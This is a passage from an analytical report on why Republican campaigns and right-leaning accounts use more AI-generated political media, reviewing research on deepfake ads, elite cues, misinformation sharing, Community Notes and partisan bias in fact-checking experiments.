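The survey shows a smaller partisan gap than the ad tally. Republican staff were 1.7 times as likely as Democratic staff to use AI for ad creative, but a dollar of Republican ad spending was four or five times as likely as a Democratic dollar to go to an AI ad. Using AI for ad creative includes asking a chatbot for three versions of a slogan, which no coder would flag. Republicans who use AI may also use it more heavily, or in more conspicuous ways that trackers notice. The 4.9 is therefore best read as a ratio for visible AI, and the ratio for all AI use in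 advertising is probably lower.

### Who runs the ads, and against whom

Most of the ads that drew attention in the autumn were deepfakes of Democrats. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes examples from six races, all from the Republican side. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia getting beauty treatments. The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon and saying that "God was non-binary". In Michigan, a super PAC showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed at a board game with a "Death to America" card. That ad had a written and a spoken AI disclosure, while the Ossoff ads had none.

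Some of the material is harmless by comparison. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an AI ad about a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to pay children for their teeth. The ad is synthetic media, but few people would call it a deepfake.

Democrats have made synthetic attacks too. Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, describes a largely AI-generated video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey boxes Trump. The walker picture came from a Democratic strategist. KEYT recalls two of the best-known early cases, one from each party, and both targeted a member of the attacker's own party. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, and in 2024 a consultant working for the Democrat Dean Phillips was behind a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice.

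Primaries might therefore have inflated the Republican numbers early in 2026, when the party had expensive contests in Texas, Georgia and Kentucky. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one ad from the Texas primaries included an AI-generated scene of the Republican Wesley Hunt in a polling place. But the Republican share rose after the primaries ended, when the gap should have narrowed if fights among Republicans were driving it.

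Super PACs could explain why the partisan gap is larger in ads than among candidates. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber's study of US candidates found Republicans' AI use only about 5% higher than Democrats'. That count leaves out outside groups, which accounted for 82% of recent ad spending in the Ohio Senate race and 77% in Texas. Unlike a candidate, a super PAC doesn't have to answer for a fake video at the next debate. It also can't coordinate with the candidate it supports, so it may lack footage and find AI a cheap substitute. If so, much of the gap in ads comes from Republicans' reliance on super PACs rather than from how Republican candidates behave. Breaking down the AI ads by type of sponsor would test this. Part of the contrast may also come from the two studies covering different material.

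### Strategic and ideological reasons

Ridout told Fortune that the gap reflects the Republican Party's friendlier view of AI. Ridout argued that campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react, and that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favorably because leaders such as Trump have championed building AI infrastructure. This explanation is partly ideological, since it depends on the party's view of AI, and partly strategic, since it depends on what campaigns expect to lose by using it.

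Republicans are only relatively friendly to AI. In a poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% called it mostly bad. People who like AI may also still object to deepfakes. Greenwood reports a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Even if the remaining 5% were all Republicans, around nine in ten Republicans must have objected. Voters who condemn the tactic in a survey may still forgive it when their own side uses it, and campaign staff may be counting on that.

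Fear of backlash could still hold Democrats back more, because some have publicly opposed deepfakes and would look hypocritical using them. Talarico had tried to ban political deepfakes as a state legislator and called Paxton's ad a lie, which would make it hard for him to air a deepfake himself. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) describes Democrats as betting that voters' concerns will turn AI into a liability for the other side. That strategy works only if Democrats mostly abstain. Their restraint would then be tactical, and they could reverse it if it stopped working.

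The parties differ more clearly in their internal rules than in their fear of backlash. In the Anchor Change survey, 32% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans had a formal AI policy, while 21% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans had no policy. Even if all nine Democrats with a formal policy were forbidden to generate media, and would otherwise have done so at the Republican rate, the share of Democrats generating media would rise only from 25% to about 45% without those policies, still well short of the Republicans' 61%. Formal policies could account for at most a bit more than half of the gap. The real share is likely much smaller, because many policies permit generation with review, and because cautious campaigns are the ones that write policies.

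Incumbency is another possible strategic explanation. Challengers have less to lose and need attention, so they might take more risks with AI. Ossoff, Kathy Hochul in New York and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania were all Democratic incumbents facing Republican attacks. Nationally, however, Republicans held both chambers of Congress until Democrats won them in the 2026 election, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads* (2026). If challengers take more risks, Democrats should have used AI at least as often as Republicans. Incumbency may help explain who gets attacked in a particular state, but it can't explain why Republicans use AI more nationally.

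If Republicans use more AI because of their attitudes toward it, as the ideological account holds, the gap should last as long as those attitudes do. If they use more because they expect little punishment, as the strategic account holds, the gap should shrink in later elections, after a few campaigns are punished for using AI or after Democrats decide that they lost a race by abstaining.

### From leaders to followers

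None of this yet explains why ordinary accounts on the right would share more AI images. The elite-cue explanation connects the two. It has four steps:

1. Leaders on one side post more synthetic media.
2. Their followers see it.
3. The followers come to regard it as normal, or at least as something their own side won't punish.
4. The followers share more of it themselves.

The ad data support the first step for campaigns. For Trump, the evidence is PolitiFact's count of 36 AI posts in about nine months, or one every eight days. That isn't a high rate. If he posted ten times a day, AI items made up little more than 1% of his feed. But a cue from the president doesn't need to be frequent to work if newspapers cover it widely. The White House's altered arrest photograph, for example, was a single post.

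Studies of links to news sites show that the partisan gap among leaders is older than AI images. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, compared the links that members of Congress posted on Twitter with ratings of the sites' trustworthiness. From 2016 on, Republicans increasingly linked to untrustworthy sites, and the gap between the parties grew faster after Biden's election. Among German and British members of parliament, the differences between left and right were smaller and mostly stable.

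In *When Do Parties Lie?*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) extended the comparison to 32 million tweets by parliamentarians in 26 countries. The best predictor of spreading misinformation was belonging to a radical-right populist party. Neither being on the right nor being populist was enough by itself. If leaders' cues drive what followers share, the partisan gap among followers should also depend on what kind of party leads the right.

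Canada fits this explanation poorly. Scholars don't usually class its Conservative Party as radical right, yet right-leaning Canadian accounts on X posted AI images at about 1.5 times the rate of left-leaning ones. Canadian users can also see what American politicians post, so those on the right may be copying them. But the explanation becomes hard to refute if foreign leaders can be invoked whenever a country's own leaders don't fit it.

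The second step, exposure, differs between ads and posts. A television ad reaches both Democrats and Republicans. If exposure were enough to make deepfakes seem normal, Georgia voters in both parties would have become more willing to share them after a month of Ossoff ads. The elite-cue explanation predicts a change mainly among Republicans, because they trust the sender. Comparing voters in states with many AI ads and states with few would help distinguish between these explanations.

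*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) reports an experiment, run shortly before the 2016 election, in which people could direct a donation to an anti-immigration group. Fewer people agreed when they thought others might find out, but this reluctance disappeared among participants who had just learned that Trump was certain to win their state. Private willingness to donate hardly changed, so the news seems to have altered what people thought others would tolerate rather than what they believed. Similarly, a person who always found crude AI fakes funny might begin to post them after seeing the White House do it. However, the experiment gave people news about Trump's popularity rather than an example of his behavior to copy.

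To show that followers copy elites, people usually cite Mosleh and Rand's finding that users who followed less truthful elites shared news from lower-quality sites. We would expect this if followers copy elites, but users also choose whom to follow, so these users may have been sharing such news already.

*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) examines Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts, including prominent ones, after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. People who had followed those accounts then shared less misinformation. The followers did not choose the removals, which makes it easier to identify their effect. But the attack also changed what people were posting that week, and the researchers say they can't determine how much of the decline the removals caused. Followers may also have shared less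 because they saw less misinformation to reshare, not because their sense of what is acceptable changed.

### Do leaders follow their audience?

Politicians watch what their supporters respond to, so they could be copying their supporters instead. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, compared the topics that members of Congress and the public discussed on Twitter in 2013 and 2014. Legislators were more likely to follow the public's attention to an issue than to lead it, and they responded more to their own party's supporters than to the public at large.

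The dates of the AI evidence suggest the same for paid advertising. In the summer of 2024, Chen and colleagues already found more superspreaders of AI images on the right than on the left, while campaigns of both parties together spent almost nothing on AI ads. Republican campaigns' AI ads followed in 2026, so they can't have caused the pattern found in 2024. Better video tools explain some of the delay, since a convincing 30-second ad was much harder to make in 2024 than a still picture.

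Leaders can also change their followers' minds, at least on policy. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) told some survey respondents that Trump supported the liberal position on an issue and others that he supported the conservative one. They could do this because Trump had taken both positions at different times. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. The researchers assigned the positions at random, so the shift can't be explained by Trump following his supporters. But the experiment did not measure sharing, and agreeing with a policy in a survey is a smaller step than posting a fake picture under one's own name.

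With AI images, leaders and followers probably influence each other. Some of Trump's AI posts were reposts. In such cases, a supporter makes a picture, Trump shares it with millions of people, and other supporters learn that he might share theirs too if it is good enough. This loop would widen an existing partisan gap but would not have created it.

An experiment could measure the strength of that effect by randomizing the cue. Researchers could show some Republicans and some Democrats an AI image that their own party's leader had posted, show others the same image from an unknown account, and then ask everyone whether they would share it and which of several other AI images they would share. If the leader's name raised sharing of only that image, people would be endorsing the leader, but if it also raised sharing of the unrelated images, the norm for sharing AI images would have changed.

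## Data on misinformation sharing, and who decides what is false

Researchers have counted AI images in only a few elections, but they have measured who shares false or unreliable news since 2016, and those data cover more people, platforms and years. If people on the right already shared more unreliable material before image generators existed, then an explanation that applies only to AI, such as Republicans' friendlier view of the technology, accounts for less of the partisan gap in AI images.

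Misinformation is only a proxy for synthetic media, though. AI content need not be false, and the Tooth Fairy ad in the New York governor's race presumably misled nobody. Most false posts also don't involve AI. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) counted 1,253 fact-checking articles for February 2026, of which 211 (17%) dealt with AI material. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026), from that summer, reported 210 of 1,361 (15%). EDMO attributed the summer's increase mainly to AI-generated fan videos for the men's World Cup, which have little to do with partisan politics.

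On X the AI share is lower still, at about 7% of the posts with a published Community Note in Drolsbach and colleagues' data, so the partisan split among all misleading posts is almost no evidence of the split among AI posts. Suppose 70% of all noted posts come from the right. That total is possible if the AI posts are evenly divided and the right's share of the remaining posts is 71.5%, or if every AI post comes from the right and its share of the rest is 68%.

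### Links to unreliable sites

The early studies counted links to low-quality news sites, defined as sites that a specified group of raters considers untrustworthy. As with AI images, a few accounts did most of the sharing. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues found in 2019 that 0.1% of the Twitter users in their sample had shared nearly 80% of the links to fake-news sites during the 2016 election, and that the people most likely to engage with such sites were older and conservative. Guess, Nagler and Tucker reported the same year that most Facebook users had shared no such links in 2016. Conservatives shared more of them than liberals did, but most of the sites were pro-Trump. For the 2020 election, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg found that about 2,100 "supersharers", or 0.3% of a large panel of registered voters on Twitter, shared 80% of the panel's fake news. Republicans were overrepresented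 among these supersharers.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether such differences could explain why Twitter suspended more conservatives than liberals. They identified 100,000 people who had posted election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election and checked nine months later whom Twitter had suspended. According to MIT Sloan's press release, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. People in the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

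The closeness of those two ratios means little, because Twitter suspended people for many reasons and nobody outside the company knows why it suspended these users. The nine months also include the purge of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the Capitol, an unusual event that mostly affected one side. The researchers conclude only that unequal suspensions are not in themselves evidence of bias, because the two groups behaved differently. They do not rule out that Twitter was also biased.

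Some people who used #Trump2020 may have been mocking Trump, but mockery is less likely with an appeal to vote such as #VoteBidenHarris2020. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that "#trump" and "#donaldtrump" were among the six hashtags that Democratic-aligned channels used most. If some of the Trump group were his opponents and behaved like the Biden group, the actual difference between the two candidates' supporters was larger than the measured difference between the two groups.

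Mosleh, Yang and colleagues then looked for the same association in seven other datasets, covering people in 16 countries from 2016 to 2023. These included the Facebook posts of survey respondents in 2016, the Twitter posts of another group of respondents in 2018, and a survey experiment on false claims about COVID-19. Conservatives shared lower-quality material in all seven. But people who post election hashtags are not typical voters, and David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that the findings don't necessarily apply to conservatives in general.

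### Changing the raters

Journalists, academics and professional fact-checkers usually judge what counts as "low-quality." Critics on the right argue that these people lean left and give low ratings to whatever conservatives read. JD Vance made a related complaint in the 2024 vice-presidential debate, accusing technology companies of "silencing their fellow citizens."

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the judges. They took 60 news sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake), and had eight professional fact-checkers rate how trustworthy each one was. They also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Democrats and Republicans. A politically balanced rating gives the two parties equal weight:

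**balanced rating = ½ × Democrats' average + ½ × Republicans' average**

On a scale of 1 to 5, a site that Democrats rate 4 and Republicans rate 2 gets a 3, and so does a site with the opposite ratings. To score below 2, a site must get low ratings from both parties.

*Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine wary of the concept of misinformation, describes how sites ranked on the balanced ratings. The New York Post and the Daily Mail did relatively well, along with The New York Times and The Washington Post. Sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now ranked at the bottom. On these ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user still shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. The Trump group also shared far more of them when the researchers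 used ratings from Republicans alone. Mosleh and Rand likewise found that people who followed less truthful politicians tended to share lower-quality news, whether fact-checkers or balanced crowds did the rating.

So left-leaning raters can't be producing the gap, unless Republicans are also biased against their own side's media. A subtler problem with asking the public is that people may give low ratings to any site they haven't heard of. If conservatives share links from many obscure sites and liberals from a few famous ones, even Republican raters would rate the conservatives' sites lower, whether or not those sites publish more falsehoods. Professional fact-checkers should be less prone to this mistake, since knowing the sites is part of their job. Fact-checkers might be biased, and ordinary Republicans might be uninformed, but both groups' ratings led to the same result, so explaining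 it away would require two different errors in the same direction.

The choice of sites is harder to defend. Someone had to compile lists of "fake" and "hyper-partisan" sites before they could be rated. If the compilers searched more thoroughly on the right, left-wing junk sites would be missing, and even a balanced panel can't give a low rating to a site it never sees. Picking the sites with the most traffic in each category helps only if the lists were reasonably complete.

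A site's reliability also doesn't establish whether a particular claim on it is true. Unreliable sites publish some true stories, reliable ones publish some false ones, and screenshots and AI images usually come with no link to a site.

### How a Community Note gets published

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied individual posts instead of sites and relied on the judgments of X users, made through Community Notes. X shows a proposed note to a post's readers only after its "bridging algorithm" finds enough agreement between raters who usually disagree.

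X has published the algorithm. In its basic form, it models each rating as a sum:

**predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)**

The software estimates every term from the ratings alone, without information about anyone's party. It places two raters far apart on the viewpoint scale when they have tended to rate the same notes differently. If only raters at one end of the scale like a note, the slant term accounts for their approval and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If raters at both ends like it, slant can't account for their approval, so the helpfulness estimate rises. X shows the note once that estimate passes a set threshold.

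Renault and colleagues collected 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, covering posts by 39,140 users whom they could classify as Republican or Democratic.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that became helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.31 |

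People proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and each of those notes was about 1.5 times as likely to win agreement across the viewpoint scale. The last ratio, 2.3, is the product of these two, and the researchers emphasize it.

This breakdown matters because Democrats may write most of the notes, and note writers do tend to target the other side. But if Democrats had flooded the system with partisan complaints, many would have been weak, and a smaller fraction of the notes on Republicans' posts should have been rated helpful. In fact, a larger fraction was. After Renault and colleagues adjusted for the post's topic and the author's follower count, verified status and volume of posts, the odds that a note was rated helpful were still 63% higher if the post's author was a Republican.

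However, a note can fail for reasons other than the post's accuracy, such as poor sourcing or arguing with an opinion. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in this period, and only 13 were rated helpful. His posts may have been nearly all accurate, or they may have attracted many angry conservatives who wrote poor notes, in which case real errors could have gone uncorrected. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale to every Democrat in the data. Martel (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, argues that political motivation may lead people to write many good fact-checks. If so, the number of sound notes on Democrats depends partly on how many skilled and motivated Republicans take part.

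The system seems to produce agreement more easily on synthetic media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) does not divide posts by party, but it compares AI-generated posts with other misleading ones. It found that notes on AI-generated videos reached consensus 36% of the time, against about 30% for other videos. The first note also arrived later, after 11.3 hours on average instead of 9.1. People who disagree about immigration can presumably still agree on visible signs of AI generation, such as a hand with six fingers.

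Renault and colleagues' ratio also helps fill a gap in the evidence on AI images. Drolsbach and colleagues compared misleading AI posts with other misleading posts, but did not show which political side posted more misleading posts overall. If most came from the right, and the AI posts leaned further right, then the right probably posted most of the misleading AI material that received notes on X. This is an inference rather than a count, because the two datasets cover different languages and dates.

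### What else could produce a ratio of 2.3

Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans received more notes because they posted more than Democrats, using a sample of 474,394 English posts containing "the" from 2014 to late 2024. The Republican share of posts grew considerably after Elon Musk bought the platform, but Democrats still posted more, so adjusting for the number of posts should raise the ratio of Republican to Democratic notes.

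The researchers assigned people to parties differently in the two samples. For the notes, they combined three methods: Mosleh and Rand's score based on which politicians a user follows, an older score that also uses follows, and a language model that read up to 500 of the user's recent posts. They kept a user only if at least two methods agreed. For the sample of ordinary posts, they used Mosleh and Rand's score alone. When they used that score alone for the notes as well, the ratio was 1.7. This is a better starting point than 2.3 because it uses the same method as the base-rate check.

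The older score alone gives a ratio of 2.1. The score runs from −2.5 (strongly liberal) to 2.5 (strongly conservative), and Renault and colleagues counted everyone at or below 1 as a Democrat. Unless the real midpoint of American politics is near 1 on this scale, that cutoff counts some moderate conservatives, and any notes on their posts, as Democratic. A lower cutoff would have raised the Republican count. The combined method may give the highest ratio because it drops people whom the methods classify differently, which leaves clearer partisans on both sides. Another possible reason is that the language model's input sometimes included the misleading posts themselves when it classified their authors by party.

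Visibility is a more serious problem, because people can only write notes on posts they see, and the base-rate check counts posts, not views. The audit with test accounts found that X's feed favored right-leaning content during the 2024 campaign. Its figures imply that, with equal audiences on each side, a right-leaning post would get about 1.35 times the views of a comparable left-leaning one. If proposed notes rise in proportion to views, removing this difference would lower the 2.3 ratio to about 1.7, and the 1.7 ratio to about 1.3. Views could also affect whether a note is published, since that requires enough raters. The adjustment for follower counts should correct for some of that, but not for the effect of the feed. These numbers are rough, and Democrats' larger volume of posts works in the opposite direction, but visibility could still account for a good part of the ratio.

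All the notes date from Biden's presidency, when Republicans were in opposition. An opposition party has more reason to attack the government, and some of its attacks will be false. Reason points out that after Trump lost in 2020, his supporters were naturally the ones sharing claims about a stolen election, while in 2016 it was Democrats who had a defeat to explain away. But a president's own posts draw a lot of scrutiny, as Biden's did. The timing doesn't seem to matter much for links to low-quality sites, because some of the seven datasets in the 2024 paper come from Trump's first term and show the same association. Notes could be different, and repeating the same count on notes written since January 2025 would test that directly.

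### Who picks the topics

Using politically balanced raters addresses the critics' concern about bias in the ratings, but not their concern about how the content is selected. Fact-checkers decide which claims to check, experimenters decide which headlines to show, and note writers decide which posts to dispute. Even if raters judge every item fairly, the results can be lopsided if one side chooses the items.

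This complaint is strongest for health, because official advice on COVID-19 changed over time and conservatives were often the ones disputing it. Renault and colleagues also found the largest gap in health, with Republicans responsible for 81.9% of the posts that had a helpful note. But their share was also 73.3% for politics, 68.8% for science, 66.9% for miscellaneous topics and 63.7% for the economy. Without health, the ratio of Republican to Democratic posts would still be at least 1.8, so the gap doesn't depend on one contested subject, though note writers could be selecting posts unevenly within each topic.

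Scientists have sometimes claimed more than this evidence supports. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms restrict users because of their views, and several researchers submitted comments. One response in Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* attributes any heavier moderation of conservatives "largely" to their own behavior, including their sharing of low-quality content. Rand, quoted by MIT Sloan, says the asymmetry in enforcement is what one would expect if fact-checkers were doing their job. That may be right, but the data show differences in both behavior and enforcement, and it is still unclear how much the first causes the second.

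A better design would take a random sample of each side's posts, weighted by how many people saw them, so that nobody chooses the cases, and ask a balanced panel to judge every post. Work on images would be especially useful because images are more like synthetic media than links are. Reason mentions earlier research in which Republican-oriented images on Facebook were much more likely than Democratic-oriented ones to be rated misleading.

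### Where people find material against the other side

Even if Republicans share more misinformation than Democrats, they may be no more careless about what they share, because more misinformation may be available to them.

Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users and linked their answers to what they had posted. Three of the researchers report in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* that, of 2.7 million tweets, 85,344 linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of these links (under 4%) went to sites with a history of publishing fake news. Most of those sites were pro-Republican. People who strongly disliked the opposing party shared the most fake news. Political knowledge and analytical reasoning ability made little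 difference, which counts against the idea that people share falsehoods out of ignorance.

Strong dislike of opponents also predicted sharing of mainstream news, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to share mainstream stories that suited their side. To find out why Republicans shared more fake news, the researchers collected over 500,000 headlines from the front pages of news sites between 2016 and 2019, then used software to score how negative each was and identify which party's politicians it mentioned. Centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets were more negative about Republicans, while pro-Republican mainstream outlets were about equally negative about both parties. Only the pro-Republican fake-news sites were consistently more negative about Democrats. Democrats could therefore find damaging stories about Republicans in an ordinary newspaper, but Republicans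 with the same motive had to look further from the mainstream.

Headline tone is a crude measure of criticism. "Trump condemns deadly attack" is a negative headline that mentions a Republican without criticizing him. Osmundsen and colleagues also warn of a possible "bias in reality", since Trump was president for most of the period and newspapers may have had more bad news to report about his party. If the supply explanation is right, the gap should have narrowed under Biden, because mainstream outlets had a Democratic administration to criticize and Republicans would have needed fake news less. But Renault and colleagues still found a sizable gap in 2023 and 2024. Their finding is based on notes rather than links to fake-news sites, so it doesn't refute the supply explanation, but it makes it less likely to be the whole answer.

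Image generators let people who can't find a damaging picture of an opponent make one. If Republicans use AI to fill a shortage of hostile material, AI should be more common in their attacks than in their praise. Chang and colleagues' Instagram data fit this prediction, since AI images were more common in posts attacking Democrats than in posts supporting Republicans. But AI images were more common in posts supporting Democrats than in posts attacking Republicans, perhaps partly because of the excitement over Kamala Harris's candidacy.

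*How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* offers another reason that the supply of misinformation could be uneven. In its mathematical model of two sides competing for public opinion, the side that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. A model can show only that this is possible. This one also implies that the gap should reverse when the other side becomes less popular, but the link-sharing data from 2016 to 2023 show no reversal.

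### What people see before they share

Researchers need to know what people saw to separate how much misinformation they encounter from how inclined they are to share it. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, tried to estimate this from more than 260 million tweets about COVID-19, posted between January and July 2020. They scored each user's partisanship and factual reliability based on the sites the user linked to. They scored each user's exposure based on the sites linked to by everyone the user had retweeted.

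Conservatives saw and shared more misinformation. But the correlation between partisanship and reliability was only −0.198, so partisanship accounted for about 4% of the variation in reliability between users. There were many reliable conservatives and unreliable liberals.

Rao and colleagues also subtracted the reliability of what each user saw from the reliability of what that user shared, so a negative result means the user shared less reliable material than they saw. Hardliners on both sides tended to have negative results, with liberal hardliners playing the more active part, while moderates tended to share better material than they saw. Exposure was lopsided, but the propensity to share worse material than one saw was associated more with extremity than with being on the right. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Author Correction*, likewise withdrew a sentence from their abstract that had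 associated ideological extremity with exposure to misinformation among conservatives but not among liberals.

Rao and colleagues' measure of exposure leaves out the many accounts in a user's feed that the user never retweets. Someone who saw a lot of misinformation but ignored the people posting it would be counted as having seen none. Measured exposure therefore resembles sharing more closely than actual exposure does, which probably exaggerates how much of the gap exposure can explain.

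Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used simulated viewers in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Every week from April 30 to early November 2024, they set up 21 new TikTok accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Software watched up to 400 Democratic videos on some accounts and up to 400 Republican videos on others, then recorded TikTok's recommendations over the next six days. After exclusions, 323 successful runs and more than 280,000 recommendations remained. Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations.

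Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side, and nearly all of that difference came from videos attacking Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

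Popularity doesn't seem to explain this. The team built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had ranked videos by likes, comments, follower counts and similar measures. None produced a Republican skew as large as the real one, and most produced a Democratic skew. The supply of videos could still be responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the 50 largest Republican-aligned channels had more followers in total than the 50 largest Democratic-aligned ones, although they had published fewer videos. The choice of training videos may also have mattered, because eight of the 12 Democratic creators were officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, and TikTok may treat their audiences differently. In *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers,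 says the study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent."

This audit has the strongest design of all the evidence on exposure, because the researchers controlled what each account watched. It measured partisan content rather than falsehood, though the team also compared the transcripts with 20,950 false headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact. Fewer than 1% of the videos of each political stance were close matches. Republicans on TikTok had more videos that suited their politics to pass on than Democrats did, but nothing in the audit indicates that a larger proportion of those videos were false.

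## Experiments that show both sides the same items

The accounts in the TikTok audit were software and couldn't choose to share anything. Experiments with people can measure that choice while holding exposure equal, by showing participants on both sides the same items and asking whether each is true or whether they would share it. Any gap between the sides then comes from how people judge the items or how willing they are to share them. Most of these experiments use headlines or invented posts rather than AI images, so they provide only indirect evidence about synthetic media.

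### Judging truth and favoring one's own side

Truth discernment is how much more a person believes, or is willing to share, true items than false ones. People also tend to believe congruent items (those that favor their own political side), whether or not they are true. Someone can be good at spotting falsehoods and still believe their own side's stories more readily.

Suppose Ann is liberal and Bob is conservative, and they judge news in exactly the same way. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 6 (completely accurate), each of them gives these ratings:

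| | Favors own side | Favors other side |
|---|---|---|
| True item | 5 | 3 |
| False item | 3 | 1 |

If they see equal numbers of all four kinds, true items average 4 and false items average 2, so each has a discernment of 2. Now give them both the same eight items, four true and four false. Three of the true ones favor liberals, and three of the false ones favor conservatives. Their discernment becomes:

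**Ann: (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 4 − (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3**

**Bob: (5 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 − (3 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1**

Ann now looks much more discerning than Bob. She also looks more biased, because she rates items that favor her side 3 points higher on average than the others, while Bob's difference is 1 point. The mix of items produced both differences, since Ann and Bob still judge items in the same way.

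### A random sample of news

Experimenters usually choose their headlines by hand, so the mix of items can bias the result without anyone noticing. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) instead drew items at random from 775,282 Google News articles and from 710 items that three fact-checking sites had rated completely true or completely false, all from late 2019 and early 2020. The final sample had 40 usable political items from each source, of which 49 were true and 31 false. Raters from both sides then judged which side each item favored, and 1,393 Americans each rated the accuracy of eight items on a 0-to-6 scale.

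On a seven-point scale, people who called themselves extremely liberal rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.6 points for people who called themselves extremely conservative. The regression also implies that extreme liberals rated items favoring their side about 0.56 points higher than items favoring the other side, while the most conservative participants showed no reliable preference. These differences are modest, and truth and ideology together explained only about 5% of the variation in what people believed.

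Ann and Bob showed the same combination, with the liberal both more discerning and more swayed by congruence. The real result may have the same explanation, because the false items in the sample leaned more conservative than the true ones. When Clemm von Hohenberg drew subsets in which true and false items favored each side equally, both differences tended to disappear. But the mix of items may not be the whole explanation. In a regression that took both truth and congruence into account, conservatives still discerned less well among stories that favored the other side, by about the same amount as before, although the estimate just missed statistical significance.

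Balanced items suit a study of which side judges news better, but predicting which side will end up believing more falsehoods requires the mix of items people actually see. Clemm von Hohenberg's sample doesn't quite have that mix. Half of its items came from fact-checkers, which is why 39% of the sample was false even though all 40 items from Google News were true. The conservative lean of the false items may also partly reflect which claims the fact-checkers chose to check.

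Conservatives in the study trusted the media less (r = −0.32). But controlling for media trust did not fundamentally change the link between ideology and discernment, nor did controlling for digital literacy or education. If distrust of the media makes people on the right more likely to share fakes, it probably doesn't do so by making them worse at recognizing false news.

### Headlines are a sample too

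Clemm von Hohenberg also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that did balance its items. Americans rated 24 Facebook headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favoring each party. Clinton supporters told true headlines from false ones better than Trump supporters did. Clemm von Hohenberg then checked whether the researchers would have found the same result with a balanced set of only 16 headlines, using four of the six in each category. There are more than 50,000 such sets. In 500 drawn at random, Democrats had a significant advantage only 49.2% of the time. In the rest, the researchers would have reported no difference or even the reverse.

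The original finding still has some support, because both the full set of headlines and the average draw favored Democrats. Some draws would lose statistical significance simply because an average over fewer headlines is noisier. But every draw came from the same 24 headlines, and a completely new set could have differed more. Experimenters take care to recruit enough participants, but to generalize about "false news" they also need enough headlines, and they usually use very few. An experiment that shows a single deepfake to thousands of people has a sample of only one from which to generalize about deepfakes.

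### The claims that spread most

For *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions* (2021), Garrett and Bond identified 10 true and 10 false political stories that were getting the most engagement on social media. They did this every two weeks from January to June 2019, each time asking a panel of 1,204 American adults about statements based on the stories. By the end, some participants had judged 240 statements.

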